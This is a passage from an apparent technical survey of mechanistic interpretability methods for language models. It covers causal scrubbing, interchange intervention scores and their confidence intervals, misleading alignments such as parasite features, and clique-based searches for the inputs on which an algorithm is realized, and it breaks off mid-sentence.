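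Suppose we hypothesize that a network computes x + y + z by storing x + y in one activation and z in another, and that no other activation affects the output. To test this on the input (1, 3, 5), the experimenter replaces the x + y activation with its value on (2, 2, 1), where the first two numbers also add up to 4. The experimenter then replaces the z activation with its value on another input that ends in 5, such as (7, 0, 5), and sets all other activations to their values on random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still output 9.

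Researchers often score the outcome by the share of loss recovered, where loss is a measure of how badly the network's predictions fit the correct answers:

(loss at chance − loss after scrubbing) / (loss at chance − original loss).

The chance level is the loss when the network's outputs are paired with answers to randomly chosen inputs. If the loss is 5 at chance, 1 for the original network and 2 after scrubbing, the hypothesis recovers 75% of the difference between the chance loss and the original loss.

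In the "p and q" network, scrubbing replaces h1 with its value on a random input that has the same p, and h2 with its value on a random input that has the same q. The network still always answers correctly on three of the four inputs. On (true, true), only one of the four combinations of activations exceeds the threshold, so the network is right a quarter of the time. Its accuracy over all inputs is again 81.25%, because scrubbing produces the same 16 combinations of h1 and h2 as the swaps. Using accuracy in place of loss, with chance at 62.5%, the hypothesis recovers 50% of the accuracy above chance. Scrubbing is more informative here than the overall IIA because it shows that every failure occurs on the one input where the network depends on the small extra contributions.

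Scrubbing can also miss flaws in a hypothesis. Suppose an activation stores only x + y, but the hypothesis is that it stores x and y separately. The replacements would then come only from inputs with the same x and the same y, which have the same sum, so the test would not expose the unnecessary detail. Average loss can also hide changes in which inputs the network gets wrong. If scrubbing corrects some wrong answers and spoils an equal number of right ones, the average may hardly change, even though the hypothesis fails to reproduce the network's behavior on either group. Comparing the scrubbed output with the network's original output on each input would avoid this problem.

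Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat scrubbing and swap tests as methods within the same theory of causal abstraction. Related scores measure how well an isolated circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, and they depend on similar choices.

### Confidence limits for a sampled score

When there are too many pairs to test them all, the score is estimated from a sample. Researchers often watch the estimate as the experiment runs, and may stop when it looks good or focus their tests on pairs they suspect will fail. Either practice invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid under both.

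The researcher first has to specify which inputs and interventions the score is an average over. If the number of tests n is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n ),

where δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true score. At 95% confidence, a margin of 5 percentage points takes 738 tests, and a margin of 1 point takes more than 18,000.

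To allow checking after every test, Asiaee divides δ among all possible stopping points, giving the nth 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ, so the chance that the interval is ever wrong is at most δ. This widens the margin. After 5,000 tests it is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for an interval calculated only once.

A second construction works like a series of bets against each candidate value of the true score. If the candidate is correct, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most 5%, so a 20-fold gain rules that candidate out. This method gives narrower intervals when the results vary little, which is typical of very high scores.

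Asiaee tested both methods on a network that recognizes handwritten digits with more than 98% accuracy. The high-level models were compressed versions of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. In each test, Asiaee drew two images, swapped each remaining unit with probability p, and checked whether the original and compressed networks still gave the same answer.

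The scores depended heavily on p. One compressed network with 256 units scored 55.9% with p = 0.5 and 98.4% with p = 0.1. None of the 12 compressed networks could be certified at 90% or better with p = 0.5, but several could with p = 0.1. The large swaps probably put the network into states unlike any that real images produce, as in the "p and q" example. Whether such states should count against an explanation is a matter of judgement that a tighter confidence interval won't settle.

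The betting method needed 342 tests to certify a score of at least 95% for the network that scored 98.4%, while the Hoeffding version needed 9,849. The betting method could also distinguish two compression methods that differed by 3.3 points, because its margin was 1.6 points. The Hoeffding margin of 6.7 points was too wide to tell them apart.

Concentrating tests on likely failures was less successful. In a harder case with a true score of about 92%, certifying at least 90% took a median of 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 when the sampler learned from earlier failures. Asiaee also found that the way outputs were compared affected the score for severe swaps. With p = 0.5, one compressed network scored 67.4% when only the chosen answers had to match and 57.8% on a measure that compared the full probabilities, and the two intervals didn't overlap. With p at 0.2 or below, Asiaee detected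 no difference.

In a single comparison, Asiaee's method can show that a score is very likely above 90%, but it cannot show that the tested variables are the ones the network uses.

### Checking the measures against known explanations

Méloux and colleagues tested whether such measures can distinguish correct explanations from incorrect ones. They built a benchmark of ten simulated systems with known high-level explanations, including a gas of interacting particles, a population of predators and prey, and the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor. They paired each correct explanation with deliberately broken versions, then compared more than thirty measures. Measures based only on comparing outputs, or on finding information in the system's internal states, were unreliable. Those based on interventions did best overall.

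They also constructed six faults that were invisible in ordinary observations or appeared only under particular interventions. They ran every measure 100 times on the valid explanation and 100 times on the invalid one, and checked whether the scores differed significantly. IIA detected two of the six faults.

IIA compares only final outputs, so an intermediate variable can disagree with the explanation without affecting the score. It also leaves alone the components that the explanation omits, so it doesn't test the claim that they play no part. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose a measure called causal abstraction error. It intervenes on several variables at once, compares intermediate variables as well as outputs, adds noise to omitted components to see whether anything changes, and averages the discrepancies. It detected all six faults, but missed two when the noise was left out.

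This is good evidence that IIA can miss a wrong explanation, but weaker evidence that the new measure would work as well on trained language models. The same researchers designed both the measure and the faults, and the only neural network among the ten systems is a transformer whose weights were compiled from a program rather than learned. The noise can also make a valid explanation look worse, as it did in one of the six experiments. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived translation between the system and the explanation could still pass their test, a problem that affects IIA too.

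One experiment used compiled transformers to measure how many interventions it takes to expose a mistaken explanation. The transformers ranked the tokens in a sequence by value. The explanation was wrong only when the smallest token came first, which happens in 1/ℓ of sequences of length ℓ. A 95% chance of detecting the mistake took about 2.5ℓ interventions. This number depended on how rare the triggering condition was, and hardly at all on the size of the network.

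Researchers would need a few thousand random interventions to detect that an explanation fails on one input in 1,000. This is practical for most models, but the sample would contain only a handful of failures, too few to show whether they coincide with the network's own mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to run the interventions on inputs that the network gets wrong.

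## Why a high score may not show that the algorithm is used

Even a score of 100% over every pair of inputs doesn't prove that a network uses an algorithm on ordinary runs. A swap test involves the network, the algorithm and an alignment between them, and researchers usually fit the alignment so that the swaps succeed. A flexible enough alignment can perform computations that the network doesn't.

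### Any network can match any algorithm

The rotation in distributed alignment search is one kind of alignment map, which is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates, where the swap takes place. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network on every swap, under five assumptions:

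- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All texts and all digital images qualify.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never discards information about its input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
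- The network solves the task.

None of these concerns how the network reaches its answers.

The proof builds the map in two parts. Suppose a network correctly adds three digits, and an algorithm adds x and y first. For ordinary runs, the map gives each input its own number in every coordinate. Each coordinate therefore identifies the whole input, so the coordinate aligned with x + y is enough to work out x + y.

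The second part handles the swaps. With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the swapped list has the source's number in one coordinate and the base's number in the rest. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can convert it back into any activations. It is defined to produce activations from which the later layers output 14, the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are more than enough for every mixture to have its own.

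In effect, the map is an enormous lookup table, and it would work equally well for an algorithm that starts with y + z. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme form of overfitting. Their proof doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Perfect scores from untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training, to test whether flexible maps can be learned in practice. They tested four model sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the indirect object identification task. The aligned variable was the order of the names. The answer was always one of the two names in the sentence, so guessing would score about 50%. The alignment map was a reversible neural network, which they trained on a million swaps.

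With this map, IIA reached 100% at all four sizes on models whose weights were still random. These models can't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can. Presumably the random weights preserved enough information about the sentence for the map to determine the order of the names and push the output towards the correct name.

The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, including before this point. The score of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that linear maps reveal what a model has learned, but they say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so it may have learned part of the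 task itself.

The main experiment used new test sentences that reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the flexible maps failed on the random model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. This is good evidence that the random model's perfect score depended on memorized details of particular names.

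### Several algorithms for one network

A good score also doesn't rule out other algorithms. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. The evidence therefore doesn't single out one explanation, a problem known as non-identifiability.

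Sutter and colleagues give an example in which they knew the right explanation. The formula "(a and b) or (b and c)" always has the same truth value as "b and (a or c)". They trained a small network to compute the first formula and to store the values of "a and b" and "b and c" in its second layer. With linear maps at that layer, the first formula scored about 100% and the second about 75%. With non-linear maps, the two scores were almost equal, so they no longer clearly showed which formula the network used.

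The distinction matters for studying errors because a faulty value of "a or c" can't explain a wrong answer if the network never computes "a or c".

### The dispute over subspace illusions

The obvious response of allowing only linear maps does not remove every problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already reported one with swaps along a single direction, which are among the simplest linear swaps. Its smallest example is a network that copies a number x by computing three activations, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputting 2·h2 + h3.

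Only h3 carries the number to the output. The activation h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The activation h2 could change the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, swapping h3 makes the network output 5, as it should. Swapping along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 also succeeds. This swap spreads the difference of 4 on h1 equally over h1 and h2, changing the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output 2·h2 + h3 is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The same swap would succeed for every pair of numbers, although neither h1 nor h2 contributes to the output on ordinary runs.

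Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small, again using the order of the names in indirect object identification. In each feed-forward block, 3,072 activations feed into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. They used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in the layer 8 block and another in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had not found that this block contributes significantly to the task. Makelov and colleagues swapped activations along each direction, then repeated each swap without the direction's disconnected part.

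| Activations swapped | Preference for the right name removed | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A figure above 100% in the middle column means the swap reverses the model's preference on average. Swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, but swapping one direction inside the block removed nearly half of that preference. Most of this reduction depended on the disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the block is an illusion and the one in the residual stream is genuine.

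Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the same test to h3 in the copying network, which everyone agrees is a genuine direction. When its disconnected part is removed, swapping 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 would count as an illusion too. This figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. The supposedly illusory direction, also left at its reduced length, gives 2.6, which is closer to 5. If both directions are rescaled to length one, as in the formula Makelov and colleagues use for swaps, both give 5. Either way, the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network.

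In so small a network, there may be no fact about which direction the network uses. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that a rotation of the three activations would exchange the roles of the directions, but they argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

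Wu and colleagues also regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a swap can remove half of a slight preference without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial effects still matter, because several components often contribute to one answer, and three effects of this size would be enough to change it.

Wu and colleagues are right that nobody should take 4.2% as evidence for an algorithm, so the GPT-2 result isn't an example of a misleadingly high score. But the −8% for the whole block is hard to reconcile with the idea that the block normally transmits the order of the names.

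### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, presents a misleading alignment that scores well on a real model, which that dispute had lacked. It introduces the problem with a thought experiment. A language model that handles English agreement properly is given one extra unit in a middle layer, which holds −1 if the subject of the sentence is male and +1 if the subject is female. The unit has no connections to later layers, so the model behaves exactly as before. The hypothesis to be tested is the absurd one that the verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman".

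Suppose the model picks a plural verb when a "number" coordinate is above 0, and that this coordinate is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". The experimenter swaps along the direction halfway between the new unit, which encodes gender, and the number coordinate, with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source. The two phrases differ by 2 on gender, so the swap adds 1 to each coordinate. The number coordinate rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The opposite swap lowers the number coordinate to −1.5, and the verb stays singular. Gender appears to control the verb only because the swap turns a difference in gender into a change in the number coordinate.

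Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a combination of two directions, one that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, which the alignment map joins but the model does not. They treat the illusions of Makelov and colleagues as a special case. The separating direction can hold information that the model uses for something else, and the steering direction can be one that the model uses all the time.

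For a linear map and a single swapped coordinate, the network continues from

h′ = h_b + (r·h_s − r·h_b) w.

The swap measures the difference between source and base along r, then adds that amount of w to the base. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction. In other linear maps they can differ, so the swap can measure a difference in gender but mostly change number. It can also amplify the difference.

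Let c be the distance that the activations move along the steering direction for each unit of difference along r. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map passes every swap test if some c satisfies

(m + t) / 2d < c < g / q.

Here, 2d is the least distance between the two groups of inputs along the separating direction, and q is the greatest distance within a group. Along the steering direction, t is the distance from zero at which the output flips, m is the greatest distance of any ordinary run from zero, and g is the least distance of any ordinary run from the flipping point. The left side ensures that swaps between groups are large enough to set the output, and the right side that swaps within a group are too small to change it. Neither requires the model to connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can produce parasite features too, though they need more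 widely separated groups because a rotation can't amplify the difference.

In their experiments, they used a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates, one of which they swapped. This is only slightly more flexible than the standard method. They first tested the gender hypothesis on real models, using sentences with singular subjects. Since each sentence has many grammatical continuations, they measured how far a swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap shifted the odds in the hypothesized direction by a factor of about 17, compared with 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the factor was about 12 for both kinds of map, so the standard method may find parasites as well.

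Their second experiment is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, and *MIB* proposes that such a model might store the carried digit. Rotations had failed to find this digit, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded at layer 20. For example, a successful swap on 27 + 64 removes the carry and changes the answer from 91 to 81. A researcher could easily have stopped there and reported that Llama stores a carry.

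Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by each amount from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. No sensible method of addition uses a carry to add 3, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses a carry in this form.

They also removed the two dimensions that the map had found. Llama's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop doesn't prove that addition never uses those dimensions. But the geometry also suggests that it doesn't, because the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions could coincide. Llama may still store a carry somewhere, perhaps in a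 non-linear form.

### Controls against spurious alignments

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the lookup table, but not parasite features. It can also miss real variables, since there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. If only the more flexible maps score well, that is a reason to test the hypothesis further, not to reject it.

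Testing on new inputs is essential, and these should be more than new combinations of the same words. The random Pythia models failed as soon as the names changed. Wu and colleagues similarly criticize an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts, because such a direction may align only with the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer".

But parasite features can pass this test. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the topic of a short review, food or entertainment, control whether Llama called it positive or negative. When they tested it with different nouns and adjectives, such as "breakfast" and "concert" in place of "dinner" and "movie", the swaps still shifted the odds by a factor of about 37. A parasite feature can generalize because its two directions are real and general, even though the connection between them is false.

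Another control is to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores as high as the trained network, the score is not evidence of anything learned in training. A lower score from the copy is less conclusive, because a parasite feature may rely on directions that exist only after training.

A better control for parasites is to fit the map to a variable that nobody thinks the network uses, as in the experiment with carries that add 3. This needs no new model, and it measures how high the map can score on the network under study. If this variable scores about as high as the proposed one, the proposed one has little support.

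Another demanding test uses a new distribution, meaning inputs of a different kind from those used to fit the map. Wu and colleagues report IIA of around 85% in such tests for a reasoning task in Alpaca, another language model. This result makes memorization an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against a parasite feature, which should keep working on any inputs where its two directions do.

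### Labelling runs that go wrong

To test whether a network makes errors where it fails to carry out an algorithm, researchers must label individual runs as "realized" or "not realized". These labels are unreliable if the alignment used to assign them is poor.

The lookup table shows how misleading a high score can be. The theorem assumes a network that is always right, but nearly the same construction works for one that makes mistakes. Suppose a network adds three digits and gets 50 of the 1,000 inputs wrong. When one of those 50 inputs is both base and source, the test fails because the swap leaves an ordinary run, which the map can't change. For every other pair, the map can choose activations that produce the algorithm's answer. The score is 999,950 out of a million, or 99.995%, and each of the 50 inputs passes 999 of its 1,000 swaps as a base. A researcher would conclude that the network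 had realized x + y on all 50 and that a later step caused every error, whatever the network had done.

Parasite features could also mislead researchers in a more realistic case. Suppose Llama answered 81 to 27 + 64. The direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one might still place this run among those with a carry, because the digits in the question determine whether there is one. The researcher would then conclude that Llama had computed the carry correctly and that something else had overridden it. If the direction instead placed the run among the sums without a carry, swapping in a carry would add 10 and give 91, and the researcher would seem to have corrected a wrong carry. But the swap adds 10 by steering the output, so it would fix the answer whatever had caused the error.

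An alignment that is too restricted causes the opposite mistake of missing a step that the model computes. A researcher who used only rotations to look for Llama's carry might label the step "not realized" on thousands of correct sums, even if the model computed a carry in a form that rotations can't isolate.

The choice of training data can also create a false link between errors and failed swaps. Sutter and colleagues fitted their maps only to inputs that the model answered correctly, and *MIB* also excludes the model's errors. A map fitted to successful runs may work less well on failing ones because their activations are unfamiliar, which would make the errors look like departures from the algorithm. Researchers could check for this by fitting a nonsense variable to the same successful runs. If its swaps fail as often on the wrong answers as swaps of the algorithm's variable do, the failures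 are not evidence that the model departed from the algorithm.

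## Finding the inputs on which an algorithm is realized

A single score can hide a group of inputs on which an algorithm describes a network exactly, so several studies have searched for such groups. They treat the inputs as points in a graph and connect two points if swaps between those inputs succeed in both directions. When the algorithm describes the network exactly on a group of inputs, every pair in the group is connected, which makes the group a clique.

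### Groups in which every swap succeeds

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced this approach with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In each of its 2,678 examples, the two sentences differ in one word, and one of the two words is more general than the other. "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers", but the second doesn't imply the first. If "not" is removed from both, the second implies the first instead. The paper tests an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words, which records which word is more general. The algorithm reverses this relation if the sentences contain "not" and returns the result.

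The network was BERT, an early transformer language model, which they had fine-tuned on sentences with "not". They considered 36 places where it might store the relation, three tokens in each of 12 layers. Testing every pair of examples at every place would have taken almost 300 million swaps, so they tried a sample of swaps at each place, chose the most promising place, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for each ordered pair.

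No known method finds the largest clique in a big graph in reasonable time, so Geiger and colleagues used a shortcut that removes poorly connected examples until only a clique remains. This shortcut found separate cliques of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If the swaps had made BERT's answers random, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 members would have been below 10⁻⁸. The largest clique involves only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the dataset, so its members are related in meaning.

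Together the four cliques contain only 9% of the examples. Geiger and colleagues point out that the algorithm could be realized on more of them, because the shortcut can miss bigger cliques and BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs. They also swapped whole lists of activations, which may be too coarse.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues applied the method to harder sentences that combine negation, adjectives and words like "every" and "some". The algorithm compares two sentences word by word, then phrase by phrase, until it labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neither. The researchers tested one intermediate variable at a time on 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. The largest clique for BERT had 383 examples, and was for the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "odd idea" and "idea". Other variables gave cliques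 of between 55 and 214 examples. An older type of network, which got only 46% of test examples right, never produced a clique larger than 25.

Activations that have no effect on the output can also produce a large clique. If every example in a group has the same value for a variable, swaps within the group shouldn't change any answers, and swapping inert activations won't. Geiger and colleagues therefore required the clique to include at least one swap that should change the answer. This rules out completely inert activations, but a single such swap among thousands meets the requirement.

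They also tried slightly different variables, adding a word to the comparison or leaving out one or two. Every alternative gave a smaller clique, but some came close to the original's 383 examples. One that also depended on the subject of the first sentence reached 372, so the result is only weak evidence for the exact variable they proposed.

Pîslar and colleagues object that this kind of test is too rigid, because a single failed swap disqualifies a group. A group of 100 inputs involves 9,900 swaps between different inputs. If one swap in 1,000 fails at random, about ten will fail, and the researcher has to discard inputs until no failures remain, even though the algorithm may describe the whole group almost perfectly.

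### Combining algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues relax the test by allowing some swaps to fail and by letting different algorithms describe the network on different inputs. Their main example is the GPT-2 model that always gives the right sum of three numbers from 1 to 10. Each candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which can be a single number (x, y or z), a partial sum (x + y, x + z or y + z) or the total. They searched for each variable in the residual streams of all six tokens of the prompt, using up to 256 dimensions, and got similar results with 64 and 128.

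In the middle layers, where no partial sum fits exactly, x + y and z both score higher than every other candidate except the full sum. This makes sense because a network that has added x and y still needs z as a separate value.

A high score for x + y doesn't prove the network has added the two numbers. If the swapped dimensions contain x and y separately, the swap replaces both, and the output changes as it would if the dimensions contained the sum. Better evidence of addition is that swaps of x + y succeed where swaps of x alone fail.

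A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and assigns an algorithm to each. For example, the network might start with x + y when x is at most 3, start with y + z when x is between 4 and 6, and compute the total directly when x is larger. On any input, only the variable for that input's group has a value. The model assigns the trivial algorithm to inputs that no informative algorithm fits. The trivial algorithm computes the total in one step, without specifying how the network does so.

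Pîslar and colleagues use the trivial algorithm to define the strength of a hypothesis:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm / all inputs).

They measure faithfulness by interchange intervention accuracy. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to x + y gives full strength but only the faithfulness that x + y achieves across all inputs. Between these extremes, a researcher can set a minimum faithfulness and look for the strongest hypothesis that meets it.

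The search uses one graph per algorithm, with the 1,000 inputs as points. Each pair of inputs has a weight of 0, ½ or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps between them succeed. The procedure is greedy, which means that it takes the best option available at each step without reconsidering earlier choices:

1. For each algorithm, rank the unassigned inputs by how well they connect to the others.
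2. Add inputs to a group in that order, as long as the average weight within the group stays at or above the threshold.
3. Keep the algorithm with the largest group, and assign those inputs to it.
4. Repeat with the remaining inputs until no algorithm meets the threshold, then assign the rest to the trivial algorithm.

In a small example, x, y and z can each be 1 or 2, so there are 8 inputs and 28 pairs. The weights for one algorithm add up to 8, an average of 29% per pair. With a threshold of 40%, the procedure keeps five inputs, whose ten pairs average 45%. A second algorithm has no successful swaps among the other three inputs, so the procedure assigns these to the trivial algorithm. The resulting hypothesis has a strength of 5/8, or about 62%, and a faithfulness of 45%.

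At layer 7 of the real network, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the threshold was between 90% and 100%, but not at 80%. The strongest hypothesis combined all the candidates. However, an input assigned to "z is stored separately" adds as much to a hypothesis's strength as an input assigned to "x + y has been computed", even though the first claim describes much less of the method.

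These groups may also reflect differences in timing more than differences in method. The network could add x and y on every input but finish by layer 7 on some inputs and by layer 8 on others. So if an input is outside the x + y group at one layer, the network may still compute the sum for it at another layer.

### The Boolean task

The second task in the study is to evaluate logical expressions such as "not ((not X) and Y)". Each expression has two truth values, an "and" or an "or" between them, and three places where a "not" can appear, so there are 64 possible inputs. Pîslar and colleagues again fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it made no errors.

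One algorithm applies any inner "not" to X and to Y, combines the results, and then applies any outer "not". Another first moves the outer "not" inside, using the rule that "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)", so the example above becomes "X or (not Y)". The candidates include variables from both algorithms.

At layer 10, one combination of two variables covered 56 of the 64 inputs (88%), and every swap inside its groups succeeded. It used whether an inner "not" applied to X for some inputs and the value of X after both the inner and the outer "not" for the others. Each variable alone covered less than 50% of the inputs with perfect faithfulness. Another combination reached 75%. At a faithfulness threshold of 80%, every candidate covered all 64 inputs, so combining them did not increase coverage.

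These figures are less impressive when compared with what inert activations would achieve. "A and B" is false whenever B is false, whatever A is, and "A or B" is true whenever B is true, so on half of the inputs, changing anything about X shouldn't affect the answer. Inert activations would pass every swap among those 32 inputs, for a strength of 50% at perfect faithfulness. A second variable aligned with inert activations could cover 16 of the other 32 inputs, those that share one value of that variable, bringing the total to 75%. The single variables therefore did no better than this baseline, and the best combination beat it by eight inputs.

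Addition is a more demanding test, because no more than 100 of the 1,000 inputs share a value of x + y.

Choosing a group and scoring it on the same swaps also inflates the score. If 90% of the pairs among 1,000 inputs were connected at random, the largest clique would still have about 70 members, even though they had nothing in common. If a group reflects how the network works, it should be possible to predict which new inputs belong to it.

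### Buckets and new inputs

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li and colleagues propose a method that adds this check. It starts with an algorithm and an alignment that score above chance but below perfect. The researcher discards the inputs the network gets wrong, runs swaps between the remaining inputs, and connects two inputs only if the swaps succeed in both directions.

Li and colleagues next look for groups of inputs, which they call buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. In a group of 100 inputs, up to 99 of the 4,950 pairs can be unconnected. The search runs once from each of the ten best-connected inputs, repeatedly adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected. The largest resulting group is kept as a bucket and removed from the graph, and the search can then be repeated on the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit in no group go into a final bucket.

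Finally, the researcher trains a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input. The classifier can use properties that a person has labelled or features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The properties or features that predict the bucket may show what the original algorithm left out.

Li and colleagues demonstrate this on the formula "(a and b) or c". The input is six tokens, and a, b and c each depend on whether two particular tokens match. GPT-2 small, trained on the answers alone, reached 99.7% accuracy. Their first hypothesis contained only the final answer. An alignment for the answer near the end of the prompt scored almost 100%, but another at an earlier token in layer 7 scored about 78%.

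Bucketing the inputs at this earlier location produced two groups. In one, "a and b" was always false, and in the other it was always true. Swaps within each group nearly always succeeded, while swaps between groups often failed. An activation that stores only c would explain this pattern. The hypothesis predicts that a swap will give the source's answer, but the network would combine the source's c with the base's "a and b":

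| | Source: "a and b" false | Source: "a and b" true |
|---|---|---|
| Base: "a and b" false | Always succeeds | Fails if the source's c is false |
| Base: "a and b" true | Fails if the source's c is false | Always succeeds |

We can check this explanation against the score. If a, b and c are independent and each is true half the time, "a and b" is true for a quarter of inputs. The base and source then differ on its value in 3/8 of pairs, and the source's c is false in half of those. Swaps should therefore fail 3/16 of the time, which gives a score of about 81%, close to the measured 78%.

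Based on the buckets, Li and colleagues added "a and b" to the algorithm as an intermediate variable and searched for it. They found a nearly perfect alignment at a later token in layer 7 and a partial one in layer 5. When they repeated the procedure on the partial alignment, a was always false in the main bucket, so they split "a and b" into a and b. This gave them the whole algorithm, which computes a, b and c, combines a with b, and then combines the result with c. A separate search found c and a at the two locations where the partial alignments had been.

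In both rounds, classifiers could predict which bucket a new input belonged to, whether they used the truth values of a, b and c or features from a sparse autoencoder, so the buckets are unlikely to be accidents of the sample. Li and colleagues conclude that the network computes "(a and b) or c" rather than the equivalent "(a or c) and (b or c)". Finding "a and b" supports this, but searching for "a or c" as well would test it more directly.

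The method also needed some knowledge of the answer. The researchers could recognize what separated the buckets because they already had a, b and c as labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure works only on a task that someone has already described.

### Finding an item in a list

Pretrained language models not trained specifically for the task under study give a more realistic test. One well-studied task is to read a list such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and answer "Who loves pie?" The model has to connect each person with the right food, which researchers call entity binding. Studies with two or three pairs had supported a positional algorithm, in which the model finds the position of the pair that contains "pie" and returns the person at that position.

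Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this algorithm on longer lists and compared it with two alternatives, which they call lexical and reflexive. The lexical mechanism carries the word in the question forward and uses it to look up that word's partner. The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has found.

The experiment uses pairs of inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. In one example, the base input lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source input lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The experimenter copies the last token's residual stream from the source into the base, shortly before the model retrieves the answer.

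| Mechanism | What the swap carries over | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. Many of the remaining answers were items near the position the swap had specified, so the model seemed to represent the position imprecisely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and checked it in two of them on all ten versions of the task.

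The mix also depended on the question. Tokens can receive information only from earlier tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" the model can't store "tea" at the token "Tim". This means it can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking up the partner of "tea", so it used the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group. When the answer came last, it mostly used the lexical mechanism.

A reflexive pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer, since swapping either one should make the model answer "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore used a source whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the base. The model didn't answer "cod" after a swap at the usual layer, as expected if the swap had carried over a pointer to a word the base didn't contain. It did answer "cod" after a swap one layer later, when it had already retrieved the answer, which rules out that the model never names items that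 aren't in the list.

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each item i in the list a score:

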